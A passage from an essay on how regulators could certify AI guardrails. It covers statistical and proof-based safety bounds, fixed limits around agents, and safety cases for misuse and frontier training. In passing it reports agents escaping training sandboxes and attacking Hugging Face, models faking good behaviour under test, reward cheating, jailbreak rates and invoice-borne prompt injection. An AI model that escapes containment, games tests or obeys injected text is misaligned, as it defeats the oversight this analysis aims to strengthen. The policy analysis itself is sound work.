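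RoMA also needs a model that outputs scores for a fixed list of categories, which a chatbot's answers are not. A tester could use it on a safety classifier, which sorts requests into "block" and "allow", but the result would not cover the main model behind the classifier.

RoMA treats failures as accidents, like a scratch on a lens, and Levy and Perl state that it makes no claim about "coordinated adversarial attacks". A classifier that lets a dangerous request through in only one of 100,000 random rewordings could therefore earn an excellent certificate, even though an attacker would search for that one.

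For that reason, this method would not justify calling a guardrail "certified" if people attack it. Levy and Perl open with language models that stop refusing harmful requests after small changes in wording, so readers could easily assume that the certificate would cover jailbreaks. Something like "tested against random rewording" would be more accurate. It would also be safer legally, because they suggest that a certified failure rate might serve as a benchmark in court, and a developer shouldn't be able to answer a claim about a jailbreak with a certificate that doesn't cover jailbreaks.

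### Certificates built for language models

Newer methods avoid some of these problems because they were designed for text generation. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output that holds with a chosen probability, using conformal methods like Dobriban's ranking of 99 requests. Developers who try many guardrail settings and keep one that passes are more likely to pass by luck, so *C-SafeGen* also limits the chance that any unsafe setting passes, which would be a sensible rule for a regulator to copy. But like other conformal guarantees, it needs future requests to resemble the ones in the sample, and attackers will deliberately send requests that differ from them.

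*Lumos* (2025) includes attacks in the sample. For each of ten prompts, it draws 50 jailbreaks at random and calculates lower and upper bounds on how often the model stays safe. The bounds averaged 39 and 90 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, and 52 and 76 percent for Qwen3-4B. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems, but the wide ranges show how imprecise such bounds can be. The best lower bound for any prompt was 79 percent, which would not be enough for a certificate even if the law tolerated one failure in five.

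The upper bounds were more useful. On three prompts, Qwen3-4B stayed safe at most 21 percent of the time, so a regulator could have rejected it for those prompts with some confidence. But the jailbreaks came from a fixed source, and a person who adapted each attack to the model's previous answer might succeed more often.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a single prompt. The upper limit comes from ordinary sampling and an old statistical formula. The method for the lower limit is new and requires access to the model's internals. Alessandro Abate, one of the four researchers, is the EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

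In one proposal, a model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path, which the model supplies. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, guided by how the model's internal signals differ between harmful and harmless answers. Whenever it reaches harmful text, it adds that path's probability to a running total. The true probability of harm is at least this total, even if the program searches badly, because unexplored branches can only add to it.

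For example, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, their search used only about 1,000 tokens of computation to prove that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10 percent, so the true probability could be anywhere between those two figures. More sampling would lower the upper limit.

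A regulator could use the lower bound to prove that a model breaks a rule, though not that it complies with one. If a rule allowed at most one harmful answer in a million for this prompt, the search would have shown that the model failed and provided an example of the harmful text, without waiting for a rare answer to turn up by chance. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues also study rare answers, but they produce estimates, which could be too high. A company could dispute such an estimate by pointing to sampling error, but it could not dispute this bound that way.

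The definition of a harmful answer is open to dispute. In several of the experiments, an answer was harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, such as the name of a hacking tool. Under that definition, a warning not to use the tool is harmful if it names the tool, while detailed instructions that avoid the listed terms are not. Nazeri and colleagues allow a human moderator or a trained classifier to decide instead, but then the proof is only as reliable as that moderator or classifier. They leave extending the proof from one prompt to a range of prompts for future work, although a law on guardrails would need that extension.

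### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification would remove the need for statistical estimates. A program called a solver takes the full description of a small network and a rule, such as "for no position in this range does the network advise turning left". It looks for an input that breaks the rule and returns either that input or a proof that none exists. The proof applies to every input in the range, including any an attacker might choose, which a random sample could miss.

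The work grows very quickly with the size of the network. In a common design, each neuron either passes a signal on or outputs zero, depending on the input. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, which makes proofs about ACAS Xu possible. Exact Count did worse on the same networks because it has to measure all the unsafe inputs, while a solver can stop at the first. But every ten additional neurons multiply the maximum number of combinations by about 1,000, and language models have billions of parameters.

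Faster computers and better solvers would not be enough, because there would still be no mathematical definition of "help with a weapon" for them to check against.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three things that a proof about a more capable system would require. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The second is a specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can check this proof without trusting whoever made it.

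For a system that runs an electricity grid, the world model could be the equations for current and voltage, and the specification could be that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier would check each of the system's plans. Engineers already know most of these equations, and an overloaded line is easy to define.

The world model and the specification are much harder to write for a chatbot. Suppose a student asks how to grow a bacterium. A proof that the answer is harmless would need a world model that predicts what the student, and anyone the student shows the answer to, will do with it. It would also need a specification that separates acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones in all those cases. If either is wrong, the answer could be dangerous even if the proof has no errors.

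Dalrymple and colleagues reply, roughly, that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can cover a limited task or a limited set of disasters, and the guarantee can be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. This is a good answer for the electricity grid but a less convincing one for a general-purpose chatbot, because a chatbot limited in this way is no longer general-purpose, and a verifier can't tell from a list of disasters which sentences lead to them.

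Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints from semantic ones, which helps to show where proofs can work. Structural constraints concern what is physically or logically possible, such as a warehouse's capacity or the rule that goods leaving a depot must first have arrived there. Semantic constraints concern the content of an output, such as whether it is fair or has the right tone. A program can check structural constraints exactly, but most guardrails on chatbots are semantic.

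Nobody appears to have built the combination of world model, specification and verifier for a general-purpose language model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme under Dalrymple to develop the necessary tools. Dai and colleagues propose putting mathematical planning methods around AI agents, but their proposal is a design and a research agenda, so it provides no evidence yet that such a system works at scale.

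### Fixed limits around an unpredictable model

Engineers can already make firm guarantees about some of a system's actions by restricting what the model is connected to, without changing the model itself. *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) proposes surrounding a language model with ordinary software that checks everything it produces. The software blocks any output that doesn't fit the required form and may have the model try again. After a fixed number of attempts, such as three, it stops and passes the problem to a person. O'Neill argues that instructing the model to behave isn't enough, because a prompt changes the probabilities of the next words but can't force a particular output.

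Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices and wants no payment above $1,000. It can give the bank password only to a small payment program. The agent has to submit a form to this program with a recipient and an amount in dollars, and the program rejects any amount above $1,000. No prompt can get a larger payment through, because the agent has no other route to the bank. The check is a few lines long, so an inspector can read all of it. If the limit were only in the agent's instructions, a message hidden in an invoice might persuade the agent to ignore it.

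The guarantee covers only what those lines specify. An attacker who can't get $18,000 in one payment might get it in 20 payments of $900, so the program also needs a daily limit. It then has to handle two forms that arrive at the same moment, or both might pass before either counts towards the total. Even with these checks, an approved payment of $900 may still go to a fraudster.

| Limit | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
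|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission | No payment above $1,000 | That the company owed the $900 it paid |
| Output format | Every answer is "approve", "reject" or "refer to a person" | That the answer is correct |
| Isolation | The agent can't contact systems outside its own network | That people who read its output won't act on bad advice |

None of these limits would help if the same company let the agent advise customers on their savings. The program could check that the advice is under 200 words and contains no web links, but not that following it would leave the customer better off. O'Neill's own design has the same problem. Ordinary software tests the form of an output, then a language model checks whether the content makes sense and answers "pass" or "fail". That answer is not deterministic, even though the software around the model is.

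A fixed limit also depends on people installing it correctly. In 2026, agents in several leading developers' tests reached outside systems, even though the tests were supposed to be isolated. Even a sound argument that an isolated agent can't attack anyone doesn't apply if somebody has left the network connected by mistake. Regulators would therefore have to inspect the installed system as well as the design, for example by having a tester try to send data out through every connection, and repeat the inspection whenever the developer changed the network.

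Practitioners already treat containment and statistics as different kinds of assurance. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior engineers and managers in fields such as banking, defence and car-making. The paper lists containment and statistics separately among four ways organizations come to trust a system, and suggests that the assurance has to match the authority an organization gives the AI. By that logic, an agent that drafts payments for a person to approve needs less assurance than one that sends them itself.

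A law could use the same division. For payments, file deletion and control of machinery, it could require a fixed limit outside the model, and the system would fail if an inspector found any way past it. This rule wouldn't need a tolerable failure rate, so politicians would not have to defend one. For advice, especially dangerous information, the law would still need a statistical limit and skilled attackers to test it. Developers might prefer that their agents be judged mainly on the fixed limits, which they can pass with certainty, but a limit on payments would not stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen.

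## Safety cases: an argument for safety in place of a single pass mark

Fixed limits and measured failure rates each cover only part of a guarded model's behaviour, so a regulator still has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, and in the industries that developed the method, a regulator decides whether to accept it.

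### From oil platforms to AI

The method developed largely in British safety regulation. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament required commercial nuclear sites to hold licences, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants in writing. In July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The platform had fire pumps, which an inspector with a checklist could have confirmed, but the crew had switched them to manual start because divers were working in the water, and nobody could reach them during the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators analyse such combinations of hazards themselves and submit the analysis as a safety case. Since the 1990s, no platform in British waters has been allowed to operate until the regulator has accepted its case. Railway operators had a similar duty from 1994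 to 2006.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been adapting the method to frontier models. AISI says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which a case covers only "a given application in a given environment". A case for a chatbot that answers students' questions therefore doesn't cover the same model running code on a company's servers.

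The easiest case to make is that a model is too weak to do the harm, which AISI calls an inability argument. Once the model is strong enough to do it, the developer has to argue that the guardrails work.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer claims that a model in training will not attack outside computers. It could show that the training computers have no internet connection, which is a fixed limit. It could report that 300 independent attempts to break out all failed, which puts the success rate of such attempts below about 1 percent. It could also show that an alarm reaches an engineer who can stop the run, which is procedural evidence. If the isolation fails, the engineer may still be able to stop the model after the alarm.

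OpenAI has published some procedural evidence of this sort. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed July's attack on Hugging Face with its new monitoring switched on. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which in the original attack was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

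The September catch is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it expanded the monitoring. But one catch is also consistent with a system that misses most escapes, and nobody can count the escapes that went unnoticed. The response to alerts is easier to check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. An auditor could use the logs to check whether they did.

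### A worked example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full safety argument for an imaginary developer. Three of its six authors worked at AISI. Without guardrails, the developer's assistant could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a beginner as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

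If the harm is a biological attack, the top claim is that the guarded assistant does not raise the risk of such attacks above a threshold, T. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant could push the risk above T only by helping beginners along one known route | Tests of what the unguarded model can do, which experts interpret | Statistical, plus judgement |
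| While the guardrails are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the added risk stays below T | Attacks by a hired red team, identity checks on accounts, and a calculation of how far delay discourages attackers | Statistical and procedural, plus judgement |
| The developer will keep the guardrails in place and effective | Written commitments, and the absence of any outsider able to remove the guardrails | Procedural |

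The developer could also support the second sub-claim with deterministic evidence by cutting the assistant off from laboratory equipment and online suppliers, so that no prompt could make it order materials itself.

Most of the work goes into supporting that second sub-claim. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered, and the red team tries to get the answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The contractors on the red team own no shares in the developer and earn a bonus for beating the guardrails. They may start with the easiest requests. A separate team works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. When a contractor does something that would get a customer banned, the developer leaves the account open but adds that time to the contractor's record.

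The red team measures how long jailbreaking takes, and the developer has to convert that time into risk. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them a day. This takes r/Q days without guardrails and r/Q + E(r) days with guardrails, where E(r) is the time lost to jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker who spends the longer time on a guarded model is as likely to succeed as one who spends the shorter time on an unguarded model. Under this assumption, guardrails help only to the extent that the delay makes attackers give up.

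The following figures are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack, and because of the guardrails, they must spend two days jailbreaking the model for every day of useful help. An attacker then needs three months to make as much progress as they would in one month with an unguarded model.

| How long the attacker persists | Attackers per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
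|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 | 0 | 0.05 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Three months | 3 | 0.01 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.05 percent |
| One year | 1 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Expected successes per year | 10 in all | 0.0013 | 0.0190 | 0.0051 |

Subtracting the first total from the others gives the risk that the assistant adds. Unguarded, it adds 0.0177 attacks a year, or one every 56 years. Guarded, it adds 0.0038, or about one every 260 years. If T is one additional attack in 200 years, the guarded assistant passes.

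### The weakest step

The guarded assistant fails if there are 14 attackers a year instead of ten, in the same proportions. No red team can find out whether the true number is ten or 14. In the written-out case, the only evidence given that the calculation's assumptions and inputs are cautious enough is "Expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

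Universal jailbreaks cause a separate problem, because an attacker needs to find one only once. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although every system they tested could still be bypassed. A beginner would probably need longer than AISI's specialists. But even ten hours adds very little to an attempt that lasts three months, so a guarded assistant with a universal jailbreak that keeps working would be almost as dangerous as an unguarded one.

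The imaginary developer relies on speed to prevent that. It retrains its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, pays people who report them, and buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a beginner to afford. If its red team shows that the risk is heading towards T, it has one month to improve the guardrails or restrict access. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a response within one month was fast enough. The three months came from example settings, however, and a real developer would have to justify its own settings.

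The approach suits slow attempts at misuse better than fast ones. Clymer and colleagues concede that such a safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats for future work. Those threats include much of what worried officials about Claude Fable 5, since a jailbroken model might write a working cyberattack in an afternoon.

Evidence in a safety case can also go out of date. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model. OpenAI paused access to the model. A regulator would be wise to put an expiry date on any evidence about how models behave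 under test.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, the day the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a structured, written safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A test before release comes too late for this stage, because OpenAI's agents had already broken out of training and test environments. OpenAI had applied a rough version of the idea in August, when it held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

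The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the technical measures. Developers should:

- clean up training tasks that reward cheating;
- attack their own containment, using versions of the model taken from the training run;
- keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter;
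- install monitoring that pauses a run automatically.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picks out the operational steps. Before a run, staff write down how it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run, and the developer must describe the remaining risk.

OpenAI names no overall acceptance standard in the parts that these accounts describe, and in effect a run passes when three senior employees approve it. OpenAI says developers should track how often a model recognizes a test and set "blocking thresholds", but neither account gives a value for these. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

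By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said guardrails should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For almost any guardrail, reasonable people could disagree about whether it does that.

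Mowshowitz thinks the September list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about any method that works by listing risks. He would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the containment held. That seems right, because a developer that records only successful escapes learns too late that the model tries to escape.

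### Published cases and outside reviews

Developers have promised such arguments more often than they have published them. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes one developer's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels". The closest to a published safety case is probably Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025. Anthropic argued in it that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating but questioned parts of the reasoning. The review was useful, but the rating was not expressed as a number.

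In the EU, the reports that companies send to the AI Office under the Code of Practice also resemble safety cases.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that their work will complement its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

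- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These would make good sub-claims in a safety case, because each one could turn out to be false.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that OpenAI dislikes, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. The assessors also have no power to stop anything, whereas Britain's offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case.

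### Writing towards a conclusion

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to think so. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard that caused the fire.

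A frontier developer with a launch date has an even stronger incentive to reach the same conclusion. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in 2026 in a letter that described a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints". Three executives who approve a training run may be sincere and still share that confidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Robinson wants laboratories to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against individual mistakes.

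The usual remedy is to have someone else argue that the model is unsafe. A regulator could pay a second team to write the strongest case for this and require the developer to answer it point by point. *Safety cases explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that writing the safety argument out helps because a reviewer can point to the assumption under which it fails. The regulator could also require the developer to name the weakest step in its argument. In the worked example, the developer would have to state that the verdict changes at 14 attackers a year, and a critic could start there.

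### Numbers that look firmer than they are

Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each of six sub-claims, and the top claim needs all six. If the possible errors are independent, the reviewer should be only 53 percent confident in the top claim (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If a single mistaken assumption would undermine all six, the figure could be as high as 90 percent. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth, so a developer that reported a single percentage for the whole case would be claiming to know more than it did.

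Clymer and colleagues respond to uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the margins of caution multiply. If a developer doubles each of four inputs that it multiplies together, the estimated risk rises 16-fold. The estimate for the guarded assistant in the example would go from one additional attack in about 260 years to one in about 16 years, and the assistant would fail badly even if the original figures were correct. Clymer and colleagues recognize that evaluations this cautious might raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. A regulator would learn more from a range of results, with the most important input identified, than from one cautious number.

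### Who decides what is acceptable

Even a perfect risk estimate has to be compared with a benchmark to judge whether the risk is acceptable. British regulators have published such benchmarks for other industries. The Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

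Frontier AI has no such figures. Clymer and colleagues leave the value of T for others to set, and AISI set aside the question of thresholds in its work on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with not posing "unacceptable risk", which is a fair definition but doesn't help a legislator. The British figures don't transfer easily because they describe the risk to one person, and a biological attack could kill many people at once.

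A shortage of reviewers makes it harder to settle these questions case by case. Apollo's six people will spend four months, or two person-years, on one group of claims at one company. If five developers each released four models a year and each model needed as much work, reviewers would spend 40 person-years annually on sabotage alone, with biology and cyberattacks still to review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent, so few people are likely to have much experience judging them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It could train reviewers and keep their methods consistent, though the companies would again be helping to set the standards they are judged by.

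### Where the vagueness goes

A safety case still leaves the reviewer to judge much of what a word like "safe" means, but it also breaks the word into smaller claims, some of which an inspector can verify. In the worked example, an inspector could use records to check whether the contractors owned shares, how long they took to beat the guardrails and whether the developer retrained its classifiers every 24 hours. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the test requests resemble those of real attackers, how many attackers there are and what T should be.

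A safety case would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. If Anthropic had submitted one before the release, it would presumably have included the sub-claim that no known jailbreak gave users cyber capabilities they couldn't get from other models. Officials who received Amazon's report would have had to say whether it disproved that sub-claim. If their real concern was Chinese access, they would have had to object to a different sub-claim, about who could open an account.

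The regulator would still have very wide discretion. If it wanted to block a model, it could always find an assumption it didn't believe, and if it were under pressure to approve one, it could accept "expert assessment" every time. Legislators could narrow this discretion by fixing T and the shared assumptions in advance, and by requiring a regulator that rejects a case to name the sub-claim it rejects and the evidence that would change its mind.
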